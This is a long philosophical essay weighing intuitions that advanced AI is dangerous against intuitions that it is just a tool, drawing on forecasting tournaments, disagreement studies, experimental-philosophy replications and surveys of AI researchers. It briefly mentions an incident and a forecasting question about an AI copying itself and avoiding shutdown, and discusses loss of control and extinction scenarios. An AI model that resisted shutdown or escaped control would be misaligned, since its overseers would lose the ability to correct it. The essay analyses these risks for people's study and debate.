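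People who fear AI have their own examples. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project in 2023 that brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group started from the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, while the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly.

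All these observations are correct. Ants survived us and many large mammals did not, so a big advantage in intelligence sometimes leads to extinctions. This gives some support to the claim that a superintelligence could wipe us out, but much less to the claim that it would.

The history of technology is just as ambiguous, since software has never wiped out humanity but nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. *Why They Disagree* sets out the reasoning of LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. LeCun says people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and he expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AIs as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy says permanent safety would require extremely complex software to run without a single bug for a hundred years or more, and that an existential disaster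 leaves no second chance.

Existing AI agents are the closest cases to the one in dispute. The sceptics in the 2023 study generally distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. One of the most informative questions Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would report by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Hugging Face incident fell short of that, but it is much closer to the disputed case than ants or spreadsheets are. By this test, the claim that AI is just a tool has become weaker since 2023.

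Those sceptics may not think it has lost much. The researchers calculated that learning the answer to the METR question would, on average, narrow the typical gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

### Modest claims

If one claim entails another, the entailed claim must be at least as probable. In Edgington's example, "it has four sides" can't be less likely than "it's square". So "a superintelligence could wipe out humanity" is at least as probable as "a superintelligence would wipe out humanity", and "no software will wipe out humanity this century" is at least as probable as "no software ever could".

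This favours the weaker version of each intuition, and these versions don't conflict, since AI can be dangerous even if it probably won't kill us.

Informed sceptics often hold the weaker version. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI in the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Few people who think software can never be dangerous would give answers like the sceptics'. The two groups disagreed far more about timing. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant in 2045.

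A related test is to prefer the more specific claim, as Moore did when he trusted his belief that he had eaten breakfast over a theory that time is unreal. But philosophers disagree about this rule. Huemer, in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, thinks that some of our most reliable ethical intuitions are abstract principles. One is that if a first plan is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. The intuitions about AI are neither particular observations nor formal principles, so neither Moore's preference nor Huemer's supports either of them.

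### Failed prophecies and failed impossibilities

Huemer says in Fake Nous that people have an embarrassing history of predicting disasters that didn't happen. Early AI researchers also promised too much. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Huemer also quotes Marvin Minsky promising in 1970 that a machine would match an average person within eight years, but notes that the quotation may be bogus.

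Simon and Newell were mainly wrong about dates. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, 29 years later than they predicted, and AI systems have since proved important new theorems. These missed dates are a good reason to distrust confident timetables, but a weaker reason to distrust the danger intuition, which doesn't include a timetable.

People who said what machines could never do have a poor record too. In 1950 Alan Turing listed things that people claimed no machine would do, including learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new. Machines now do all three. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972 and updated it twenty years later as *What Computers Still Can't Do*. He had a good case against programs that follow explicit rules, but systems that learn from examples went on to do much of what those programs couldn't.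 Huemer's confident prediction about Carlsen and the extra knight also looks worse now than when he made it.

These examples are anecdotes, and anyone can choose the ones that suit them. A 2022 tournament provides a fairer test. In it, 169 people made predictions about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to four AI results that later happened. The first three are scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

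| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. But both were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The superforecasters expected it to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

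Four results are a small sample, and they concern AI's abilities rather than catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions with known answers and their beliefs about long-term risks. So the record is a reason to doubt anyone who is sure what AI will never be able to do or when disaster will come, but it is little help in estimating how likely a disaster is.

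### Which belief is easier to debunk?

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief has causes that would have produced it whether or not it was true. Huemer explains the idea in *Revisionary Intuitionism*. Seeing tigers helped our ancestors survive because there were usually tigers where they saw them, so the evolutionary explanation of our eyesight gives us a reason to trust it. But evolution would have made parents feel obliged to feed their children whether or not there are moral obligations, because children who are fed pass on their parents' genes.

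A fully debunked belief is equally likely to arise whether it is true or false. Suppose films about killer robots would frighten 80% of viewers whether AI was dangerous or harmless. A viewer's fear would then be no evidence either way.

Critics of the danger intuition blame stories like these. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that many described AI in human terms. One stipulated that an AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its own mortality. Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic*, thinks people who imagine evil machines are projecting human traits such as vengefulness and competitiveness onto them. Huemer adds a third cause, a widespread bias towards predicting disasters, and recommends discounting any such prediction, including any you feel inclined to make.

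Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, replies to Shermer that AI safety researchers constantly warn against projecting human psychology onto machines. A heat-seeking missile needs no emotions to hit its target. An AI with a mind quite unlike ours might also be harder to predict, and therefore more dangerous. This reply defends the researchers' argument well, though the review by Bareis and colleagues suggests that many academics ignored the warning. It does little to support the intuition, because someone whose fear comes from *The Terminator* isn't relying on the researchers' argument and may never have heard of it.

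The fear also comes from experience, not just films. Piper's children failed to fool her because she was better at working things out, so her belief that the weaker party loses is more like a belief formed by seeing a tiger. The debunking argument works best against the further assumption that an AI would want to fight us.

The tool intuition also has suspect causes. Turing thought people based their conclusions about what machines could never do on the machines they had seen, each built for a narrow purpose. Assuming that tomorrow will resemble today is usually sensible, and in the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. But someone who follows that rule will judge software harmless right up to the day it becomes dangerous. Their confidence would be the same whether or not that day was close, so it isn't evidence either way.

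The novelty of advanced AI makes this worse, because the long record of harmless programs is weak evidence about programs that can plan. No direct record supports the danger intuition either, but people do have some experience of being outwitted.

Money may also influence what people say. Swoboda and colleagues mention that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, was sceptical about speculative and futuristic predictions about AI. Meta builds AI and Andreessen invests in it, so both men had a commercial reason to play down the danger. But Bareis and colleagues say that alarming claims about AI bring people attention, political power and venture capital. They list Andreessen among the influential figures behind such claims, though he has dismissed the fear of extinction. If they are right, people have an incentive to make AI sound powerful, whether they call it deadly or safe.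 Commercial interest also doesn't explain why people with no financial stake in technology companies, such as a schoolteacher who owns no shares in one, find the idea of software that kills absurd.

A successful debunking argument removes support for a belief without making the opposite belief more likely. If Dora learned that her belief that AI is dangerous came entirely from films, she should stop counting her fear as evidence, but she would have no new reason to think that software is harmless. If she then learned that her belief that AI is just a tool came entirely from using spreadsheets, she would have to go back to the arguments she was supposed to be able to skip by relying on either intuition.

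### What if an equally informed person disagrees?

In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Thomas Kelly calls two people epistemic peers on a question if they know the evidence and arguments equally well and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. Conciliationists think you should move towards a peer's view when you learn that they disagree with you. The basic reason comes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who argued that if two judgments conflict, one is mistaken, and if you have no more reason to suspect the other person's than your own, you should become neutral.

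The economist Robert Aumann proved a related result in 1976. If two people start with the same priors, update them by the rules of probability and have common knowledge of each other's opinions, they can't disagree. Kelly replies that starting with the same priors amounts to agreeing in advance about what any piece of evidence would show. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* also calls the assumption of shared priors problematic. The two groups in the 2023 study clearly didn't share priors, because one read the evidence in light of slow historical change and the other in light of extinct mammals.

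Those groups hardly moved each other. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. The study by Rosenberg and colleagues found that both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of their failure to persuade each other. Three of the six concerned participants whose estimates fell said it was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to the risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in the 2022 tournament also hardly changed their minds, despite four months of discussion with incentives to share the best arguments. It suggests that they may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, since a wrong forecast about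 the distant future was unlikely to embarrass them.

Conciliationists would say both groups should have moved much further, but it isn't clear where to. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. An equally reasonable method, multiplying the odds and taking the square root, gives about 1.7%. Someone who thinks software can't wipe out humanity would find both figures far too high, and someone who expects everyone to die would find both far too low.

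Kelly argues that once you have thoroughly examined the evidence and arguments, a peer's disagreement alone doesn't make it irrational to keep your view unchanged. If you have read the evidence correctly, keeping your view may even be the only reasonable response. This is hard to apply, because someone who has misread the evidence will usually think they have read it correctly.

It also does little to protect an intuition. Kelly's defence is for people who have examined the evidence, whereas a Moorean shift lets someone reject an argument without finding its mistake. In a footnote, Kelly sets aside beliefs that are rational without resting on supporting reasons, and says he suspects they need very different treatment. An intuition seems to be such a belief.

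Some people will answer that anyone who denies something so obvious can't be a peer. Conciliationists try to block this reply with a principle called Independence, which says you must judge the other person's reliability without using your own reasoning about the disputed question. Kelly thinks there is good reason to reject the principle, according to *Online Papers*, a page of summaries of his work. He may be right in the case of hands, but in the dispute about AI, dropping Independence would let LeCun and believers in the danger, such as Yampolskiy, dismiss each other as unreliable just for disagreeing about how dangerous AI is.

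So disagreement should probably lower both sides' confidence, though nobody knows how to calculate by how much. It should do so most for people who rely on intuition alone, because those who have studied the arguments can at least say what they think their opponents got wrong.

### A high stake is not evidence

Torres concludes that superintelligence might be an overhyped risk, but that the stakes are high enough that we should proceed with caution. This is reasonable advice, but high stakes don't make the risk more probable.

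People often act on a possibility without believing it will happen. Edgington imagines a disease whose only treatment works 40% of the time and has no ill effects. A patient can take it without believing it will cure them. She also imagines two people who both believe there will be no storm. One is almost certain and takes his boat out, while the other thinks it only more likely than not and stays ashore. What they should do depends on how probable a storm is and how bad it would be, but a greater potential loss doesn't make a storm more probable.

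The same goes for AI. Suppose a precaution would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by a tenth, and count such a catastrophe as 8 billion deaths. The precaution would save 160 million lives on average at the concerned group's risk estimate of 20%, and 960,000 at the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%. Saving either number of lives might justify considerable effort, and someone could accept the second calculation while remaining 99.88% sure there will be no catastrophe.

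The calculation also has to include what we would lose by taking a precaution. Huemer, in Fake Nous, accepts that even a small chance of extinction justifies work on AI safety, and he is glad people are doing it. But he thinks AI could also avert other disasters, so he wants its development to continue. Neither the deaths that delay might cause nor the badness of extinction is evidence about how likely AI is to cause extinction.

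High stakes can also be a reason to stop relying on something you are fairly sure of. Kelly proposes that you should take a claim for granted only if you know it is true and can expect to do better by taking it for granted than by not. An engineer may be confident that a program is harmless and still have good reason to test it before connecting it to a power grid.

The word "dangerous" covers both evidence and stakes, so the two are easy to confuse. A 1% chance is dangerous if the outcome is extinction but not if it is rain. Several sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues made this point. One said that a 1% risk was high, and another said that governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance. They could agree that creating smarter beings is dangerous without changing any of their forecasts. Dora's danger claim, by contrast, is only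 about what a superintelligence would be able to do, so its probability doesn't depend on how many lives are at stake.

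## Does experimental philosophy show that such intuitions are not evidence?

Experimental philosophers survey people about the imaginary cases that philosophers use to test theories. Some of their early results suggested that people's judgments depend on things irrelevant to the truth, such as which other case they read first or where their families came from. If intuitions in general depend on such things, intuitions about AI may be poor evidence, however obvious they seem.

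### How the challenge arose

In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001), Weinberg, Nichols and Stich gave short stories to students at Rutgers University and asked whether the main character "really knows" something or "only believes" it. In one story, Bob thinks that his friend Jill drives an American car, because she has driven a Buick for years. Bob hasn't heard that someone stole the Buick and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, but most philosophers say he doesn't know it.

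In another story, a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that he is always right about the temperature, but he doesn't know this has happened. In a third, Jim trusts good evidence that nicotine alone doesn't cause cancer. Tobacco companies could have faked the evidence, but they didn't. For Jim's story, the researchers also approached adults in the street in New Brunswick, New Jersey, and compared those who had been to college with those who hadn't.

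| Story | Group | Said "really knows" |
|---|---|---|
| Jill's car | Western students | 17 of 66 (26%) |
| Jill's car | East Asian students | 13 of 23 (57%) |
| Jill's car | Students with family origins in the Indian subcontinent | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Charles and the temperature | Western students | 61 of 189 (32%) |
| Charles and the temperature | East Asian students | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| Jim and nicotine | Adults with some college | 6 of 35 (17%) |
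| Jim and nicotine | Adults with no college | 12 of 24 (50%) |

Most Western students denied that Bob knew, and most of the others said he did, so one of these majorities was wrong. Weinberg and his co-authors concluded that a philosopher who appeals to "our" intuitions has to explain who "we" are.

Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, looked for order effects, changes in a judgment that depend on what people considered just before. They used the story about Charles, a possible counterexample to the theory that knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable process. Some participants first read about a chemistry professor who knows from a leading journal that mixing two floor cleaners makes a poisonous gas. Others first read about Dave, who gets a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads and happens to be right. On a scale from 1 to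 5, agreement that Charles knows the temperature averaged 2.4 after the professor's story, 2.8 with no earlier story and 3.2 after Dave's, although neither earlier story is relevant to whether Charles knows it.

### Most of these results did not hold up

When Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan repeated the experiment with Jill's car in 2015, they found no evidence of a cultural difference. FORRT's online replication atlas records this as a failed replication in its entry on *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*. Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, lists further studies that found no cultural difference for the stories about Charles and Jim either. There may be a real difference for the story about a zoo visitor who correctly identifies a zebra but couldn't have told it from a painted mule. Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic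 Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, cite a newer study of 415 people in which Indian and Western participants again disagreed about whether the visitor knows it is a zebra.

The original evidence for the order effect was weak. Knobe points out that its p-values were .043 and .054, close to the usual cut-off of .05, and that results like these seldom replicate. *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reported failed replications. In a later test with 1,626 people, the three averages were all between 3.47 and 3.61. The researchers who ran that test did find an order effect in one of two further experiments, where people had to answer yes or no. In that experiment, 39% said Charles knew when they read his story alone, and 57% said so after reading Dave's. So the effect may appear only when the question takes a particular form.

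Claims about the effect of mood held up even less well. In one experiment with 57 people, those who had just had a disgustingly bitter drink judged other people's actions much more harshly than those who had had a sweet one. Other researchers repeated the experiment with 1,137 people and found no such effect. Knobe also describes a combined analysis of 51 studies of disgust and moral judgment, with 5,102 participants. It found a small average effect, which disappeared after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

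### Stable intuitions can still be wrong

Knobe expected to find a lot of instability and says he can't explain why there is so little. But he doesn't conclude that intuitions are usually true. In an international study, 47% of participants said that people could have free will in a universe where earlier events determine everything that happens, and 53% said they couldn't. The split was about the same in every region of the world, yet about half of the participants were wrong, whichever answer is right.

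Knobe thinks such cases often involve a conflict within each person, with one mental process pulling towards yes and another towards no. That may also be true of AI, since the same person can have both the danger intuition and the tool intuition, and may keep both whatever they have just read. Knobe would decide which to trust by studying what produces each intuition and whether either process involves a mistake. The debunking arguments about killer-robot films and ordinary spreadsheets are attempts to do this without experiments.

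Stich and Machery reject the claim that philosophical intuitions are stable. They were answering a shorter paper from 2019, in which Knobe cited 30 studies, and they accuse him of cherry-picking. In a couple of afternoons, with suggestions from colleagues, they compiled a list of 100 studies that report differences in philosophical intuitions between groups. The studies have over 40 million participants in total, or about 93,000 without the three largest.

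The list shows that groups sometimes differ, but not how often, because Stich and Machery included only studies that found a difference. They also count personality and thinking style as demographic differences, whereas Knobe accepts that these matter but treats them separately. The title of one study on the list, of 8,778 people, describes moral judgments as robust across gender, education, politics and religion.

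Knobe answers in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups* that a single study can show both a difference and a striking similarity. His example is a story for young children about Andy, who brings home a frog without caring how his friend Janine will feel about it. Most three-year-olds say that Andy does care, even just after hearing that he doesn't. Four-year-olds begin to understand that he doesn't care, and like adults, they are already more likely to say that Andy affected Janine intentionally if the frog upsets her than if it makes her happy.

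This seems the better reading of the evidence, at least for culture, age and gender. But stability is only part of what makes an intuition good evidence. Suppose people judge a kind of yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and an irrelevant change of wording makes a fifth of them answer at random. Their accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 74%. The odds in favour of their answer fall from 4 to 1 to a little under 3 to 1, so the answer is still evidence, though weaker. Experiments on wording and order can measure the share of people affected, but not how accurate people were to begin with. Nobody knows that initial accuracy for judgments about AI, though it is the number we most need.

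An intuition's value as evidence also depends on what it is about. According to *Intuition and its critics*, there is a plausible explanation of why intuitions are evidence about the concepts in people's heads. If nearly everyone calls something dangerous, we learn a lot about how people use the word, but whether a superintelligence would kill us doesn't depend on anyone's concepts.

### Does training help?

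Most of the early studies tested people with no training in philosophy. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* explains the obvious reply, called the expertise defence, that untrained people's mistakes don't show that professionals make them too. Tobia et al. point out that this defence works only if philosophers' intuitions are both different from other people's and better.

There is good evidence that philosophers' intuitions sometimes differ from other people's. Stich and Machery describe a survey by Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman, who gave a story like the one about Jill's car to 950 professors in many subjects and 224 people without advanced degrees. The philosophers' answers differed greatly from everyone else's, including other professors'. That might be because philosophers understand knowledge better, or because people who don't share the standard intuition drop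 out of philosophy or learn to agree.

The evidence that philosophers' intuitions are better is much weaker. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested professional philosophers on cases that many of them teach. In one, you can throw a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. In another, you can save the five only by pushing someone into its path. Of the philosophers who read the switch case first, 54% judged the two actions equally good or bad, a smaller share than among those who read the push case first. Later, 62% of the switch-first group endorsed the doctrine of the double effect, which helps to justify treating the cases differently because it holds that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. So the order of the cases influenced the philosophers' principles as well as their verdicts. Across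 all the scenarios, the order effects were about as large for philosophers as for the comparison groups.

To test whether the philosophers had answered too quickly, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, made some of them wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the scenario and other ways of describing it. This didn't reduce the effects. The philosophers were also no less influenced than other academics by whether a disease problem described the same outcomes as lives saved or as lives lost.

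One likely reason is a lack of feedback. A chess player who misjudges a position often loses the game, but philosophers get no such correction for their verdicts on trolley cases. Judgments about superintelligence have the same problem. People who build machine learning systems get a lot of feedback about existing systems, so whether they do better is a separate question.

### Do philosophers rely on intuitions at all?

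A more radical reply is that the surveys test intuitions, which philosophers don't use as evidence. Herman Cappelen, who co-wrote *AI Survival Stories*, argued in *Philosophy without Intuitions* (2012) that philosophers support their verdicts about cases with arguments. Max Deutsch defended a similar view in *The Myth of the Intuitive* (2015).

Their best example is probably Edmund Gettier, who in 1963 made cases like Jill's car famous. In one of his cases, Smith believes that the man who will get a job has ten coins in his pocket, because he expects Jones to get it and has counted Jones's coins. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins too. Gettier says Smith clearly doesn't know, but he also gives a reason. The belief is true because of the coins in Smith's own pocket, and Smith based it on the coins in Jones's. If that is a good reason, it supports Gettier's verdict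 no matter how many students disagree.

Defenders of intuition can reply that Gettier's reason also has to seem right to someone, since it relies on the assumption that it matters which pocket the coins are in. As Sampson said in defence of Moore, arguments have to stop somewhere.

Whoever is right about philosophy in general, this reply protects some people in the AI debate better than others. A survey showing that intuitions about AI vary with wording wouldn't weaken Soares's argument about competition for resources, or Narayanan and Kapoor's about human control. But it would weaken a Moorean shift, which relies only on how believable the intuition seems.

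### Does human-sounding language make AI seem dangerous?

Critics of the danger intuition often suspect that it comes from describing software as if it were a person. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such language changes people's views. Between January and May 2026 they recruited 900 American residents through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Participants answered questions on the same AI topics before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles.

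Four groups read neutral explanations of either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. Half of these people read versions that described the systems in human terms, and the other half read the same content without such language. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred only to the mechanisms behind them. A fifth group of 97 people read unedited excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI to nuclear weapons.

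The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if there is an effect with how probable they are if there isn't. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured the view that human-sounding language has little or no effect on 12 of their 13 measures, including fear of losing control to AI. The evidence was inconclusive on the 13th, whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, the result on losing control was also inconclusive.

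People who read the warnings became more negative about AI's effect on society, and the data were about 147,000 times as probable if this change was real as if it wasn't. They also lost some confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37, but the result on losing control was again inconclusive. Some of the drop in confidence could have come from the questions, because Hou and colleagues asked different ones about safety testing before and after the reading, and compared the fifth group only with its own earlier answers. This problem doesn't affect the result about society, because that question was the same both times.

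These results make it less likely that a few human-sounding phrases create people's fear of AI. But the participants were all American, weren't a representative sample, and read for less than an hour. Decades of films and news stories could have an effect that one session doesn't. The experiment also didn't compare "beings smarter than us" with "software that outperforms us", the difference in wording that matters most to the two intuitions.

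### What a talk at Harvard changed

On 11 March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections as well as drawing out his case. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. The main question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that nobody did much to impede AI companies. People chose one of seven ranges. The median answer moved from the range centred on 50% to the one centred on 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them.

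| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining participant had heard nothing about the arguments before. The 20% of experts who lowered their estimates were two people, so that row shows very little.

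The audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half of those who came didn't complete both surveys, so the figures don't measure what the public believes. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and the second survey came straight after the event, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the study.

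### When should a judgment change?

Experimental philosophers worry about judgments that change when nothing relevant has changed, such as when people read the same story in a different order. But a judgment ought to change when someone learns a relevant fact or hears a good argument, so the Harvard result should not be counted as another example of unstable intuitions.

At Harvard, newcomers changed their estimates most, and people who already knew the arguments mostly kept theirs. That is roughly what one would expect if people were learning something, but it is also what one would expect if a skilled speaker could persuade newcomers of almost anything. The study can't show which explanation is right because everyone heard the same case.

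A better study would also invite a speaker who thinks AI is a controllable tool, and would randomize which speaker each person hears first. If people's final estimates depended on who spoke last, that would be an order effect like the one Swain and her co-authors looked for. If the estimates were about the same in either order and hadn't changed a month later, people would probably be weighing the arguments, though they might be weighing them badly.

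### Does the challenge weaken both intuitions equally?

So far there is no evidence that experimental philosophy weakens one intuition more than the other. In their combined results, Hou and colleagues found little sign that human-sounding language made people much more afraid of AI or that mechanical language made them much calmer. The first effect would have made the danger intuition look like a product of wording, and the second would have done the same for the tool intuition.

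An experiment could separate the two by describing one AI system in four ways. Half of the participants would read about "a being smarter than any human" and half about "a program that outperforms any human". Within each half, some would learn that the system only answers questions, and others that it pursues goals for months without supervision. Everyone would say how dangerous building the system was and whether it could wipe out humanity. The text would have to state what the system can do and what it pursues. Otherwise, the word "being" would suggest that the system has goals, and people could reasonably respond to that. Each group would need roughly 390 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who call it dangerous, far more than the 23 in some of the groups from 2001.

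If describing the system as a "being" frightened people as much when it only answered questions as when it pursued goals, the danger intuition would be mostly a reaction to a word. The tool intuition would have the same problem if people who read "program" kept saying the system couldn't wipe out humanity, whatever they learned about its goals and abilities.

A second experiment could look for inconsistency. Knobe and Shaun Nichols described a universe in which earlier events determine everything. Most people said that nobody there could be fully morally responsible for anything. But most of those who instead read about Bill, who had killed his wife and children in that universe, said that he was fully responsible. People might similarly agree that no software could wipe out humanity, then say that a particular program could if it ran the world's power stations and laboratories and nobody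 could switch it off. Or they might agree that creating smarter beings is always dangerous, then call a particular system safe if it was better than any mathematician but only checked proofs. If people contradicted one general claim much more often than the other when they considered particular cases, that would be a reason to trust that claim less.

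## Does hands-on machine learning experience sharpen or distort intuitions about AI danger?

People who train AI models test their hunches all the time, unlike philosophers judging imaginary cases. They expect a change to help, run the experiment and see whether it does. If that practice improves intuition, they may be the best people to ask which intuition about AI to trust.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that an expert's intuition can be trusted when the situation contains reliable clues about what will happen and the expert has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test showed it, though at first they couldn't say how. Stock traders don't meet the first, because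 if public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, its price would have risen already.

The trader may feel just as sure as the nurse. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how well each would do. Results from the training school showed the predictions were almost worthless, but the feeling didn't go away.

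Most professionals have good intuitions about only part of their work. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. So we need to know which questions about AI its builders have had a chance to practise answering.

### What builders get to practise

People who build AI models get plenty of feedback on how current models behave and how fast they are improving. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checked predictions from a group of mostly junior AI professionals. Their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of them also gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Their accuracy about test scores doesn't show that they are right about extinction, since the two kinds of judgment were almost unrelated in the 2022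 forecasting tournament.

Even current models sometimes surprise the people who build them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, which models did much better once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than improving gradually as they got larger. Researchers disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

Nobody has practice predicting what a superintelligence would do to the world. The closest evidence comes from long-term political forecasting, where the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts were no more accurate than ordinary newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that large-scale history is too complex for anyone to forecast.

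Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise", a 2009 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, describes an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and his hunches came true. Someone who builds AI might similarly come to believe that people can always switch it off. Every model they have switched off may have been too weak to stop them, in which case their experience doesn't show whether people could switch off a more capable one.

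### What 2,778 researchers said

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people responded, 15% of those reached. To test whether wording mattered, they randomly gave each person one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

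| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities.

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the researchers asked about control gave higher probabilities than those asked the general question. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the versions were assigned at random, so the two groups are unlikely to have held very different views beforehand. The word "control" probably brought a particular kind of disaster to mind.

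Their forecasts of AI progress depended even more on wording. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked other researchers about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should have been close. One would expect this gap from people who have a lot of technical knowledge but no practice in judging the long run.

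### Did worried people skew the survey?

Critics doubt the extinction figures mean much. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, computer scientist Thomas Dietterich says he doesn't think most people who answer such surveys are "performing a careful risk analysis". A researcher who ignored an invitation to take the survey suggests it attracted junior people and people keen to be heard.

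AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a good reply to the suspicion that worried people pushed up the median. The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. About 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them took part because they were worried and gave answers above the median, removing them would move the median to roughly the current 45th percentile, which is also 5%. The median was also 5% among people who had thought about the subject only a little or hardly at all.

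This makes it unlikely that AI safety enthusiasts produced the result, although it doesn't show what the other 85% of researchers would have said. It also doesn't address Dietterich's point. If someone who has barely considered the question answers 5%, that is good evidence that they don't dismiss the danger, but poor evidence that its probability is 5%.

### Do more experienced researchers answer differently?

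Hands-on experience doesn't seem to change researchers' intuitions about the long run, at least on timing. Grace and colleagues found that neither years in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on when researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task.

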